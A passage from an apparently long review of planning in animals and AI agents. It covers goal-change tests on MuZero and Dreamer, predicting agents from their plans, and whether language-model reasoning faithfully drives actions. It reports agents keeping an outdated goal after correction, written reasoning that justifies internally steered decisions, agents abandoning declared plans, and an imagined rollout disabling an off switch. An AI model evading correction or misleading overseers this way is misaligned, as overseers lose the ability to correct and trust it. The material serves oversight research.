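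This seems to contradict Gillespie's results, but a rat whose walls have just changed has to work out a route, while a rat in the eight-arm maze only has to remember an arm. The findings would be compatible if replay before a choice guides behaviour mainly when the route is new. The two tasks also differ in many other ways, so to confirm this, researchers would have to vary how new the route is within a single experiment.

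### Replay and simulation in people

Wimmer and colleagues found a link in people between replay before a choice and the usefulness of planning, which fits this idea. Researchers can't record hundreds of place cells in healthy volunteers, so they measure activity across the brain from outside the skull and train a classifier to recognise what a person is thinking about. This method is much coarser than recording place cells.

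*Learning to select computations in recurrent neural circuits* (2026) describes an experiment that gave people a reason to simulate each step. Participants memorised a loop of nine objects, each with a colour and a category. For example, an offer might tell them to start at the taxi and go round the loop until they reached something red, gaining two points for every animal and losing one for anything else. Because the starting point and the rules changed, participants couldn't simply remember the value of each offer. In participants whose choices fitted a model-based strategy, brain activity during deliberation reflected a step-by-step simulation of the loop.

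People also seem to replan when they aren't making a choice. In *Offline replay supports planning in human reinforcement learning*, Momennejad, Otto and colleagues (2018) gave participants a problem much like the fork. Participants first learned a two-step task, in which an initial choice led to a later situation with its own rewards. The researchers then changed the later rewards without letting participants return to the initial choice, gave them a rest, and tested whether they chose differently. People whose brain activity during the rest showed more signs of the initial situation were more likely to revise their choice. Stronger brain responses to surprising rewards also predicted more replay, as prioritised sweeping would suggest.

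These people behaved like the background planner at the fork. They passed a revaluation test, but may have done so by looking up a value that replay had already corrected. Passing the test is therefore not good evidence that a person simulated outcomes at the moment of choice, at least if they could rest first. The finding is still a correlation, and people who paid more attention to the new rewards might have both thought about them more during the rest and chosen better afterwards.

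### Imagining the future and waiting for a reward

Researchers can manipulate prospection more easily than replay because they can ask people to imagine something. Most of these experiments measure patience. A participant might choose between $50 today and $80 in six months, and people often choose the smaller sum because they discount the later one. In the experimental condition, the participant first imagines a specific event in their own future, such as a holiday planned for when the larger sum would arrive. Psychologists call this episodic future thinking.

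Imagining future events seems to make people more patient. Rösch, Stramaccia and Benoit's 2022 meta-analysis, *Promoting farsighted decisions via episodic future thinking*, combined 174 results from 48 articles and found an average effect of 0.44 standard deviations. If two groups differ by this much, the average person in the group that imagined the future is more patient than about 67 percent of the other group. The effect remained after adjustments for publication bias.

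The effect varied a lot around this average. It was larger when the imagined events were positive, vivid and related to the choice, so a small change in the instructions might weaken it considerably. Participants may also guess that an exercise about their future is meant to make them patient, though Rösch and colleagues think this is unlikely to explain the whole effect. Saving for six months also requires resisting temptation many times, unlike a brief laboratory choice between two sums of money.

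These experiments are causal evidence that imagining the future can change a choice, but the mechanism may differ from a planner's. A rollout helps a planner by predicting an action's result. The participant already knows that waiting brings $80, and thinking about a holiday doesn't change that prediction. Thinking about the holiday may remind them of a good use for the money, which would be a kind of planning, or it may just make the future feel more important. The larger effect of positive events is compatible with either explanation.

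People can also make patient choices without imagining the future in this way, though the evidence here comes from one man. In 2012, Kwan, Craver and colleagues tested K.C., who had severe amnesia and could not imagine future experiences. His choices between immediate and delayed rewards were as consistent as other people's, and he discounted the future at a normal rate. He couldn't say what he would do with the money or explain why he had chosen to wait for it.

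### What carries over to machines

In Mattar and Daw's theory, brain replay most closely resembles Dyna. On that comparison, the rat evidence supports background planning more than the idea that an agent must run rollouts before each choice. The human evidence also supports background planning, but it shows signs of step-by-step simulation too when a problem is new each time.

The effect of imagination on patience probably doesn't carry over to agents like PlaNet or MuZero. Their designers set how much the agent discounts a delayed reward, and running more rollouts doesn't change that setting. Rollouts might make such an agent more persistent by revealing a distant reward or a way round an obstacle, but they wouldn't make it value the future more. A language-model agent has no fixed discount setting when it reasons about a choice, so its response to a vivid description of the future might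 be closer to a person's, though none of these experiments tested that.

The clearest evidence that rollouts can guide a choice comes from Jensen's network, which is itself a machine. PlaNet's imagined futures determine its behaviour by design, whereas Jensen's network receives the result of a rollout as one more input, which it has learned to use but could in principle ignore. The same is true of a language-model agent that reads a simulation before acting. Gillespie's rats replayed empty arms without continuing to return to them, so the presence of rollouts in such an agent is not enough to show that they guide its choices. Researchers can test whether they do by blocking or changing the imagined outcome, as Jensen and colleagues did, and checking whether the next action changes.

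## Whether planning agents follow a changed goal

At the fork, a planner needed only one trip down the left arm to correct its reward model. Correction can be harder in larger environments, where the agent may have to use experience from just one place to notice the change and then act on it everywhere else.

### The Local Change Adaptation test

In *The LoCA Regret*, Van Seijen, Nekoei and colleagues (2020) designed a test of whether agents follow a changed goal, called Local Change Adaptation (LoCA). It is a machine version of the revaluation tests that psychologists give to rats.

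The environment has two places where a run can end. At first one gives a reward of 4 and the other a reward of 2, as in the corridor, and the agent trains from starting points throughout the environment until it reliably heads for the 4. The researchers then lower the 4 to 1 without telling the agent. For a while, every run starts in a small zone around the changed reward, and the agent can't leave that zone without ending the run. It can collect the reduced reward repeatedly, but it sees nothing of the rest of the environment. The researchers then start it roughly halfway between the two ends and see where it goes.

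An agent that uses its model well should head for the 2 straight away. To do this, it has to learn the new reward without forgetting the rest of the environment, then work out how the change affects the value of places it hasn't visited since. A model-free agent can't do the last part, because it updates its values for distant places only when it visits them.

The score, called the LoCA regret, is roughly the amount of extra training an agent needs before it always goes to the better end. The researchers pause training at regular intervals, test the agent, and add up

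(1 − share of test runs that reach the better end) × training steps between tests.

If the tests are 1,000 steps apart, and an agent succeeds half the time in the first two tests and every time after that, its regret is 500 + 500 = 1,000 steps. An ideal planner has a regret of 0. In a small grid world, a planner that recalculated all its values at every step also had a regret of 0, even when the researchers cut its learning rate to a tenth. Sarsa, a standard model-free method, had a regret of about 15,000.

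Van Seijen and colleagues then tested MuZero on a version of Mountain Car, a classic task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. The car earned one reward for reaching the top and another for coming almost to a stop at the bottom, and the reward for reaching the top later dropped. MuZero's best regret was about 2,200 steps, compared with 7,300 for Sarsa, a model-free agent. MuZero therefore adapted faster than Sarsa but fell well short of the ideal, even though the task was much simpler than the games it is known for. Doubling its search to 100 passes per move made little difference.

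### Three nearly identical planners

Wan, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues (2022) simplified the test in *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods*. They evaluated each agent while its training was still confined to the zone, because most agents that can leave the zone again will learn the new reward with or without a model. An agent passes if it comes close to the best possible reward both before and after the change.

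The first comparison was between three planners in the grid world, where random moves replaced a quarter of the agents' actions. Each planner learned a model of the grid, stored a value for every position, and recalculated one value after each real move. All three learned the original task about equally fast, but only one followed the changed goal.

| Agent | What it did after the reward dropped to 1 |
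|---|---|
| Planner with a one-step model that recalculated the value of a random position | Went to the reward of 2 |
| Planner with a one-step model that recalculated the value of its current position | Mostly moved back and forth, usually earning nothing |
| Planner with a two-step model that recalculated the value of a random position | Mostly moved back and forth, usually earning nothing |
| Sarsa, with no model | Kept going to the changed reward and earned 1 |

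The planner that recalculated only its current position never revised any values outside the zone, because it never went there. The corridor example shows how this can make it move back and forth. Suppose the arms are now two-way, except that an agent at the last position before the left end can't turn back. Before the change, the fork was worth 3.24, the next position 3.6, and the last position 4. Training in the zone lowers the last position's value to 1 and leaves the others unchanged. If the planner now starts at the fork, going left still looks best, so it takes one step into the arm. From there, continuing looks worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and going back 0.9 × 3.24 = 2.92, so it returns to the fork, where going left looks best again. It will repeat these two moves until the run ends.

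This planner has an accurate map and the correct new value for the left end, but it acts indecisively because some of its values reflect the old goal and others the new one. This supports the view that planning can make an agent less coherent, although the cause here is unfinished planning rather than a wrong prediction.

Wan and colleagues think MuZero has a version of the same problem. When MuZero records a move, it also stores the value estimate that its search produced, and it later trains its value function on these estimates. During training in the zone, all the stored estimates for other places date from before the change, so MuZero keeps relearning the old values for those places.

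The planner with the two-step model failed for another reason. A one-step model only has to capture how the environment responds to an action, but a prediction two moves ahead from a single action also depends on what the agent does next. This model had learned from an agent that was heading for the old goal. In the two-way corridor, that agent would have turned back if it strayed into the right arm, so the model would predict that turning right at the fork puts the agent back at the fork after two moves. An agent planning with this model will hardly ever find the reward at the right end, however long it plans.

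Van Seijen and colleagues had already found that longer predictions make agents worse at following a changed goal. In their grid world, the LoCA regret was about 1,700 steps with a one-step model, 25,000 with a two-step model and 35,000 with a five-step model. The order was reversed when agents learned the task from scratch, so choosing a model only by how fast agents learn one task would have favored the five-step model, which was the worst at following a changed goal.

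### Old records and forgotten rewards

Wan and colleagues tested PlaNet and DreamerV2, an earlier version of Dreamer, on a simulated arm with two joints. The agents saw the arm through a camera and earned rewards for holding its tip over either of two targets. Both learned the original task, but neither adapted when one target's reward dropped. PlaNet replans at every step with a separate reward model, which should have helped it adapt.

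This time the failure came from the world models rather than the planning. Both agents train their world models on a large memory of past experience, which still held many records of the old reward after the change. *Replay Buffer with Local Forgetting for Adapting to Local Environment Changes* (Rahimi-Kalahroudi, Rajendran and colleagues, 2023) reports a later run of the same test, in which DreamerV2 predicted a reward of about 2.5 at the changed target instead of the correct value of 1.

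A simple calculation shows why a few new records aren't enough. A network that trains on conflicting records tends to predict their average. If a share p of the records of the changed target are new, the average is

4(1 − p) + p = 4 − 3p.

When half of the records are new, the prediction is 2.5, still higher than the 2 available at the other target. The prediction falls below 2 only when more than two-thirds are new, so until then even a planner that works perfectly will keep choosing the wrong target.

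Designers have a good reason to keep old data. *Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) points out that such data do not harm Dreamer's world model, because what happens after an action does not depend on the policy that chose it. This is true as long as the environment and its rewards stay the same, but once a reward changes, the old data about that reward are wrong.

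Wan and colleagues also tried deleting the old records at the moment of the change. DreamerV2 then predicted the changed reward correctly, but its predictions for the rest of the environment became completely wrong. Training a neural network on new data can erase what it learned before, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. The agent had no records from outside the zone to train on, so the new training overwrote what it had learned about the other target's reward.

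PlaNet plans at decision time and DreamerV2 plans in the background, but both failed in the same way. For this kind of change, the accuracy of an agent's reward model mattered more than when the agent ran its rollouts.

### Repairs

Wan and colleagues got one agent to pass the test by avoiding deep networks. Their agent, adaptive linear Dyna, represents each situation with a few active features from a large set, so learning about one place barely affects its predictions about others. It plans from randomly chosen situations it has visited, drawn from a large store, which lets it account for a changed reward even in places far from the zone. In Mountain Car, it earned close to the best possible reward after the change, even when half of the car's actions were random. A version with neural networks failed, even with the best settings the researchers could find.

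The 2023 study solved the problem for neural networks by changing which records the agent deletes. An agent with a full memory ordinarily discards its oldest record, but with local forgetting it discards the oldest record from the neighbourhood of the new one. New records from the zone therefore replace old records from the zone, and records from everywhere else are kept. The agent learns which situations are neighbours by first moving at random and training a small network to give similar codes to situations one action apart.

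With this memory, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural-network version of Dyna all passed. PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn from whole sequences of moves, so the researchers erased only the outdated rewards from their sequences. They kept the rest because a record of how the arm moved is still useful after its reward is out of date. In Mountain Car, the new memory needed about 30,000 records, while the best ordinary one needed 4.5 million.

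Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup (2024) made agents adapt even faster in *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Their agents divide the environment into regions with similar rewards and use a separate reward predictor for each. When a reward looks abnormal, the agent works out which region it came from, deletes that region's old records and retrains only that region's predictor. In every run, the agents divided the environment into three regions, one for each of the two rewards and one for everywhere else. The method also worked when the rewards were noisy and the floor of the zone became slippery.

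This repair gives a neural network something like the separate reward entries in Dyna's table, where one number can change without disturbing the others. But it may suit the LoCA test unusually well, because the test has only two rewards in two fixed kinds of place. An agent whose rewards depend on many things at once would be harder to divide up. The local forgetting method has similar limits, since Rahimi-Kalahroudi and colleagues tested it only on changes in reward and in environments that were easy to explore. In the arm task, a target was only about 25 actions away.

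### Newer agents

These tests covered only older agents. No published study seems to have run the LoCA test on DreamerV3, Dreamer 4 or TD-MPC2 (a more recent planner for simulated robots), so it is unknown whether they would pass without repairs. Experiments on related problems suggest that some causes of failure remain.

In *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, Yang (2026) trained DreamerV3 to control a simulated walker, then suddenly doubled gravity or halved its motor strength. An agent that continued training with its full memory recovered poorly, apparently because most of that memory came from before the change. An agent that cut its memory from about 150,000 records to the latest 10,000 recovered much better. From 30,000 to 90,000 frames after the change, it scored 459 under doubled gravity, compared with 256 for the agent that kept everything. With weaker motors, the scores were 467 and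 173.

Deleting old records hurt the agent's recovery when the change was smaller. With gravity at 1.5 times normal, the agent that kept its old records recovered to about 900, roughly its original score, while the one that deleted them reached only about 716. The evidence comes from one walking task and a few runs that all started from the same trained agent.

Yang's agent can also detect a change without being told. It monitors the errors in its predictions of what will happen next, and it detected a doubling of gravity within 1,000 frames. But this method probably wouldn't detect the change in the LoCA test, where the world moves as before and only the reward is different. Deleting all the old records would not help there either, since an agent confined to the zone would forget everything outside it.

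A world model can also become less accurate when the agent moves somewhere new, even if the rules are the same. In *Before We Adapt*, Mesbah and Wu (2026) trained Dyna-Q and TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2, in one of four rooms and tested their predictions in the others. The errors grew when the agents observed their position on the whole map, but were much more stable when the agents observed distances to nearby obstacles, which mean the same thing in every room. So an agent could have the right goal and still plan badly. Mesbah and Wu leave DreamerV3 and changes to rules or rewards to future work.

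Results are more encouraging for agents that learn about the world before they have a task. In *Building World Models from Intrinsic Motivation*, Keller, Kutscher and colleagues (2026) had DreamerV3 agents explore without a task, for example by rewarding them for reaching situations they predicted badly. The researchers then gave the agents a task by training a new reward predictor and a new policy, using only imagined rollouts to train the policy. A simulated walker could use a single world model to stand, walk or run, and the best of these agents did about as well as agents trained directly on a task. In Craftax, a game of gathering materials and making tools, the best agent scored only 51 percent as much as one trained on the task.

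In Craftax, increasing practice in imagination from 5,000 to 50,000 updates improved the agents' first attempts but left them worse at learning from real experience afterwards. At 500,000 updates, their first attempts were no better and their later learning was much worse. Keller and colleagues suggest that the policy had become fitted to the model's information about familiar situations, which lacked what the agent needed to progress further. For the walker, extra practice improved both first attempts and later learning. Background planning can therefore adapt an agent to a new goal, but too much of it in an incomplete model may make the agent harder to change again.

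### Agents that receive their goal as an input

An agent doesn't have to relearn a reward if it is given the new goal. In *Continual Reinforcement Learning by Planning with Online World Models*, Liu, Fu and colleagues (2025) gave a simulated robot arm six tasks in turn, such as opening a door and pressing a button. The planners used the same world model throughout, but received a new reward function at each switch and used it to score their rollouts. While learning, they failed at the current task 28 to 38 percent of the time on average. Model-free agents, which had to relearn their values and policies, failed 68 to 79 percent of the time.

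Even with the right goal, a planner could fail because it had forgotten how earlier objects behaved. One planner, whose neural world model trained only on the current task, succeeded 25 percent of the time across all six tasks at the end of training. An agent that stored all its experience and retrained on it succeeded 73 percent of the time, as did Liu and colleagues' agent. Their agent uses a simpler model and keeps running totals, from which it calculates the best fit to all its experience so far. This works because the physics never changes and the agent is given the reward. If it had to learn rewards the same way, its totals would still include the old ones, and it would adjust slowly to a changed reward.

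A goal can also be an image. In *WorldPlanner*, Khorrambakht, Ortiz-Haro and colleagues (2025) trained a world model on about four hours of a person moving a robot arm among objects without a particular task to do. The planner imagines camera images and scores them by how closely they match a goal image, counting only selected objects. When the researchers changed the selection, the planner switched from moving three cubes to moving one, with no further training of the world model. The planner could still use the other cubes to push the selected one.

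The researchers illustrate this switch with examples rather than success rates. They did measure success at pushing a T-shaped block to the centre of a board. The planner got the block within 5 centimetres of the centre in 92 percent of trials, compared with 70 percent for the better of two policies trained to imitate people. But these trials took place inside the planner's own world model, which gives the planner an advantage because a plan that works only through an error in the model still counts as a success.

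An agent that takes its goal as an input is easy to redirect if someone notices that it needs a new goal and the agent gives the new input enough weight. Language-model agents can give the new goal too little weight. In tests by Menon and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 sometimes kept to its old profit goal.

### Corrections that stay local

A planning agent that misses a change to its goal pursues the old goal as competently as before, so its ability to switch goals depends on whether the change reaches every part of the agent that affects its choices.

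The LoCA test resembles a situation that designers of AI systems often face. They find that an agent does something harmful in one setting, and they retrain it there so that the behaviour is no longer rewarded. If the correction stays local, the agent may still plan towards the same outcome from everywhere else. Watching the agent during the corrective training won't reveal this. In the LoCA zone, the changed reward is the only one within reach, so agents that have understood the change behave like those that haven't. To find out whether a correction has worked, designers have to test the agent from starting points outside the corrective training.

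## Predicting an agent's actions from its plans

Testing an agent from many starting points takes time, and some of the tests would be dangerous. A decision-time planner may allow a shortcut. It works out a sequence of moves and their likely results before acting, so an overseer could read the sequence and step in before the planner carries it out. At the fork, anyone who knew that the left reward had dropped could read the rollout of the planner with the outdated reward model and see where it was about to go and what it had got wrong.

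### Five moves ahead in Sokoban

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, measured how much a plan helps. They trained four kinds of agent on Sokoban, the box-pushing puzzle, and then trained a separate network, the predictor, to name each agent's next five moves. The predictor always received the current board and the move the agent had just chosen. In some versions it also received part of what the agent had computed while choosing:

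- MuZero plans by tree search, and the predictor received the rollout that the search had visited most.
- Thinker learns for itself how to use a world model, and the predictor received all its rollouts, because nobody can tell in advance which one Thinker will follow.
- DRC has the same design as the Sokoban agent of Guez and colleagues, which plans inside its network. The predictor received the contents of its memory.
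- IMPALA is a model-free agent that shows no sign of planning. The predictor received the output of its image-processing layers.

A prediction counted as correct only if all five moves were right. When the predictor had 50,000 of MuZero's past moves to learn from, its accuracy was 40 percent without the agent's plan and 87 percent with it. If mistakes on different moves were independent, its accuracy on each move would be about 83 percent without the plan and 97 percent with it. Thinker's plans helped about as much.

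Using the internal activity of DRC and IMPALA improved predictions of their actions only moderately. Chung and colleagues could not tell whether the predictor was using a plan encoded in that activity or just a more convenient description of the board. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* later used probes to find plans in a network with DRC's architecture, so a predictor designed to extract them might do better.

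An overseer can also predict an agent without looking inside it, by running a copy of the agent in a simulator. Chung and colleagues trained a separate world model alongside DRC and IMPALA, ran each agent's policy in it for five moves, and gave the result to the predictor. This worked even better than reading the plans of MuZero and Thinker, because the world model was almost perfect and the agents behaved in it nearly as they did in the real game. (The researchers did not try this with MuZero or Thinker. A simulated planner has to plan at every simulated move, so the model would have had to predict ten moves ahead instead of five.)

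So an agent can be predictable without a readable plan if people have an accurate model of its surroundings. They often won't have one, so the researchers repeated the tests in three settings where the world model made mistakes. In the first, the model was much smaller. In the second, the game ignored a quarter of the agent's moves at random, which the model couldn't represent. In the third, the screen showed the character up to one step from its true position.

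When the model of the environment was inaccurate, predictions of the next five moves generally suffered less if they came from a planner's own rollouts than from simulating DRC or IMPALA. Chung and colleagues suggest that a planner can still choose sensibly if its predicted rewards and values are roughly right, and its plan still shows what it has chosen. But an agent simulated in an inaccurate model meets situations it never met in training, such as a box that has passed through a wall, and may do things it would never do in the real game. The researchers trained only one agent of each kind in these settings, so the size of the difference is uncertain.

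### Events that don't affect the reward

Overseers often care more about whether a particular event will happen than about the agent's exact moves. Chung and colleagues colored one random empty square of each board blue and had the predictor forecast whether the agent would stand on it within five moves. The square had no effect on the game. It represented anything that matters to people but that the designers left out of the reward, like a red light that a self-driving car could run to save time.

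The plans of MuZero and Thinker made these predictions much more accurate when the world model was good. The internal activity of DRC and IMPALA didn't help, probably because an agent doesn't benefit from tracking a square that never affects its reward.

MuZero's plans showed the blue square only because the researchers had built its world model to predict the whole board. They did this for all the agents, and added a training penalty for every difference between the predicted board and the real one. The model therefore had to learn about the blue square too, although nothing in the training marked the square as important. The penalty did not make the agents play worse.

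When the researchers made the world models less accurate, plans sometimes predicted events better than simulation did and sometimes worse. In the small model, for example, the blue square disappeared from the imagined boards, so a plan could correctly show where the agent would go without showing that the square was on the way.

### What MuZero's imagined states show

The original MuZero has no such penalty, so its imagined states don't have to include anything unrelated to reward. An overseer could still read the moves and predicted rewards in its highest-ranked rollout. In Sokoban that might be enough, because anyone who knows the rules can work out the resulting board. It would be much less useful in driving, where the result of turning left depends on what other road users do.

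Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, tried to turn MuZero's imagined states back into pictures. They trained MuZero on five games together with a decoder, a network that reconstructs the board or screen from the hidden state. This made little consistent difference to how well it played:

| Game | Measure | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go (9 × 9) | Elo rating | 1,089 | 1,000 |
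| Gomoku (five in a row) | Elo rating | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | Game score | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman | Game score | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong | Game score | 19.7 | 20.1 |

(A lead of 89 Elo points means winning about five games in eight.)

In the two board games, the decoded boards were accurate for short rollouts and blurry by 20 moves. The Atari images were harder to decode. Scores, ghosts and paddles blurred as the rollouts went on, and the decoded Breakout image lacked the ball even before the rollout began. MuZero trained on five-step rollouts, which may be why the Atari images got much worse after five steps.

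Plans read from decoded images can be incomplete, because an object missing from the image may still affect the agent's choice. The ball was missing in Breakout, but an agent can't score 359 without responding to it, so the hidden state presumably contained the information in a form that the decoder did not recover.

Guei and colleagues also decoded a whole search tree from Gomoku. Some branches were impossible because they placed a stone on an occupied point or continued after one side had won. MuZero still played well, partly because its value estimates were sometimes too high and sometimes too low, so averaging them over many imagined positions cancelled some of the error. To predict an agent's actions, it's therefore safer to use the branch it favours than everything it has considered. In the Sokoban experiment, giving the predictor MuZero's three most visited rollouts instead of one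 made its predictions of events slightly worse.

Even for the branch an agent favours, the model's predictions are reliable only a few moves ahead. He, Moerland and colleagues (2023), in *What model does MuZero learn?*, trained 30 MuZero agents to balance a pole on a cart, 30 to land a spacecraft (Lunar Lander) and 20 to play Breakout. They compared the total reward each agent's model predicted for a sequence of moves with the reward the sequence actually earned. For the agent's own behaviour, the error was close to zero over very short sequences and grew steadily up to the longest ones tested, which were ten moves for the pole and the spacecraft and five for Breakout.

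The predictions also tended to be worse the less likely the agent was to choose a sequence of moves. He et al. checked every possible sequence of eight moves in the pole task and four in the other two. When they removed the policy prior, which steers the search towards familiar moves, and took the values from the model's rollouts, planning failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

An overseer can therefore trust MuZero's model more when it predicts the results of actions MuZero usually takes. The model is a poor guide to whether a safer alternative would have worked just as well, because MuZero may rarely have tried it. Plans are also likely to be least accurate in unfamiliar situations, where an overseer would most want to check them.

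A planner may also abandon a plan that someone has just read. MuZero searches again after every move, and Chung and colleagues point out that the next search may favour different actions. If a planner at a fork plans 30 moves down the left arm, but a small error makes it turn back after one step, someone who read that plan will have predicted only the first move correctly.

### Plans in words

Language-model agents plan in ordinary language, so people can read their plans. In the Imagine-then-Plan system of Liu and colleagues, for example, the imagined future is a list of numbered steps. But people can understand a written plan perfectly and still be misled about what the agent will do or why. *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026) describes a chain in which each link can fail separately. The chain runs from a model's internal computation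 to its written reasoning, and from there to its actions and to whoever monitors them.

An agent's stated final decision strongly predicts its next action. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Wang (2026) had language models play poker and write down each decision just before acting. The action differed from the written decision 0.7 percent of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, 1.4 percent for DeepSeek-Reasoner and 1.8 percent for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. When Wang instead used a simple program to guess the decision from the reasoning, the apparent mismatch was 22 to 26 percent for the two models it could be used on. Most of that mismatch came from errors by the program, which often chose an option the model had mentioned and rejected.

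The reasons were less reliable than the decisions. In another test, the models also had to write their estimated chance of winning, the chance they needed for a call to be worthwhile, and a rule for choosing. In one case, Haiku estimated a 42 percent chance of winning and needed only 16.7 percent. Its rule was to raise if the gap was more than 5 points, but it only called, because it rated the hand as marginal. Haiku broke its own rule in about 11 percent of decisions, and DeepSeek-Reasoner did so in about 3 percent. In almost all of these cases Haiku played more cautiously than its rule required, so an overseer who read only its numbers and rule would have expected bolder play. Telling Haiku to apply the rule mechanically halved the violations.

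A decision that comes one line before the action gives an overseer almost no warning. Plans for whole tasks give more warning, but agents often don't follow them. Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, asked three models to write a plan and then carry out the task one action at a time. On household, web and programming benchmarks, the agents completed all the steps in the planned order in 12 to 45 percent of runs, depending on the model and the benchmark. On a fourth benchmark, also of web tasks, they did so in 42 to 68 percent. Agents followed longer plans much less often. On the household tasks, Gemma-4-26B followed half of its plans with four or five steps, 5 percent of those with six or seven, and none of the longer ones.

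These percentages are rough, because the program that did the scoring agreed only weakly with human judges, who agreed with each other hardly any better. An agent may also have a good reason to drop a step, such as finding the mug on the table when it had planned to search the cupboard. Even then, its actions differ from the plan its overseer approved. Designers can prevent this by writing software that gives the agent its planned steps in order, and Oota and colleagues' agents usually succeeded more often with such software. A simpler remedy is to remind the agent of the plan. *From Plan to Action* (Hirzel and Jabbarvand, 2026) analysed 21,120 runs by programming agents and found that periodic reminders reduced departures from the plan. This suggests that agents often lose track of a plan or fall back on routines from training, which is less worrying than hiding their intentions.

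### Does the reasoning produce the decision?

A written plan could also justify a choice that the network had already made. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) trained a simple probe to predict from a model's internal activity whether the model would use a tool. In some cases the probe could predict this before the model wrote any reasoning. The researchers then pushed the internal activity towards the opposite decision, which changed the model's choice in 7 to 79 percent of cases, depending on the model and the benchmark. The written reasoning often justified the new choice, and a reader could not have told from it that the researchers' edit had caused the decision.

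Other experiments show that reasoning can determine an action. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, had gpt-oss-20b find its way through a small grid with a key and a locked door. They interrupted its reasoning at many points and made it choose a move at once, to track its preference. The preferred move changed six times on average before it settled, typically about halfway through the reasoning. Where the model clearly stated a decision in its reasoning, its preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens, and for much of that time a reader would have thought it was still undecided.

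Yet the text did affect the model's choice of move. When the researchers gave the model reasoning from a different situation, it gave the move that matched that reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and its original move 0.13 to 0.17. Adding one sentence in favour of the second-best move always changed the model's choice when it was less than 70 percent sure, and still did so 62.5 percent of the time when it was at least 95 percent sure. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6 percent of cases.

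Training and the difficulty of the choice may explain why the results differ. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that decides whether to intervene or stay silent. When the model answered without reasoning, a probe could read the decision almost perfectly from the start. In the version that reasoned first, the probe could read the decision only near the end of the reasoning. A model may not need written reasoning to decide whether a question calls for a tool, but may need it to find a route past a locked door. If so, written reasoning is better evidence on problems that the model can't solve without it.

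Predictions from a separate world model may have little influence even when they are available to the agent. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer*, let four models call a world model to predict an action's consequences before taking the action. On office-style computer tasks, the agents called it at least once in 25 to 47 percent of runs. On household tasks, GPT-5.6-Terra never called it. After a call on the computer tasks, agents changed their action about nine times in ten, but by the study's measure the change improved safety at most a fifth of the time.

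In another version, a program used the predictions to block risky actions, which raised Qwen3.5-27B's safety score from 76.8 to 85.1 out of 100. When the researchers replaced the predictions' content with irrelevant text, the score rose further, to 88.6, although the agent completed less of its work. Being stopped and having to try again may have made the agent more cautious, regardless of the prediction's content. An overseer who saw a warning followed by a safer action could easily but wrongly conclude that the agent had understood the warning.

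The evidence so far supports using an agent's written plans to predict its next action, but there is less support for using them to explain that action. Most of these experiments used small or mid-sized models on short tasks, so this could differ for the strongest agents.

Many overseers also can't see the full text of a model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) reports, based on developers' documentation checked in May 2026, that OpenAI gives outside users summaries of its models' reasoning and that several of Anthropic's models, including Fable and Mythos, omit the reasoning by default. A regulator or a company that deploys such an agent may have to rely on a summary, which can leave out a crucial step.

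### When a plan is good evidence of intent

An agent's intent is the outcome it chooses its actions to bring about. A plan is evidence of intent only if the agent's choice depends on the plan, and an overseer can't establish this by reading the plan. The best test is to change the plan and see whether the action changes. MuZero partly passes this test by design, because its search results determine its move. A language-model agent might pass on one kind of task and fail on another, so a test on mazes is weak evidence of how the agent will behave when handling a company's email.

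If an agent has recorded what it expected at each step, people can also compare hundreds of its old plans with what it then did, and find out how many steps ahead its plans can be trusted. Such a record is useful only for situations like those in it. Successive plans should also agree with each other, because if an agent's plan changes completely after each move, its latest plan is little help in predicting where it will end up.

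For an overseer to find a harm in a plan, the world model must have learned to predict more than reward, and the plan must extend far enough ahead to include the harm. A five-move plan can't show a collision on the tenth move. The reader must also be able to recognise the harm, and that reader is increasingly another AI model. In *Agent Safety from Within*, Jiao and Anderson (2026) tested three models built to flag unsafe behaviour on pairs of records that differed only in the description of the tool the agent had used. The models' verdicts were no better than chance, although their internal activity distinguished the safe record from the unsafe one in up to 94 percent of pairs. These were records of finished tasks, but a model that can't spot the misuse of a tool afterwards is unlikely to spot it in a plan.

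An agent's plan, like its behaviour, may fit more than one goal, even when the plan is accurate and the agent follows it. The agent's predicted rewards can help an overseer identify its goal, if the overseer can read them. Otherwise, the overseer needs plans from several situations in which the possible goals would lead to different actions.

Finally, an overseer learns more from seeing a dangerous step in a plan than from not seeing one. If an agent is about to follow a rollout that includes disabling its off switch, the overseer has good reason to stop it, even at the risk of a false alarm. If no such step appears, the agent may be harmless, but a dangerous step may also lie beyond the planning horizon, involve something the model doesn't represent, or appear when the agent next replans.

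## Checking and correcting imagined futures before the agent acts

An overseer who reads a plan in time can stop one bad action, but it would be better if the agent had never favoured the plan. Designers can try to achieve this by asking people to judge imagined behaviour to correct the agent's reward model, using software to reject or penalise dangerous rollouts, writing constraints into the planner's objective, or limiting which future rewards the agent works towards. Researchers have tested some of these methods on working agents, but others are mostly proposals.

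### Asking people about imagined behaviour

An agent that learns by trial and error has to fall off a cliff to find out that falling is bad. Reddy, Dragan and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior*, proposed a method called ReQueST, in which the agent imagines the fall and asks a person about it:

1. The agent learns a world model from recorded behaviour, without any rewards.
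2. It composes imagined sequences of moves, and a person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe.
3. It trains a reward model on the labels and goes back to step 2, until the person is satisfied with what the reward model has learned.
4. It starts to act, planning with both models.

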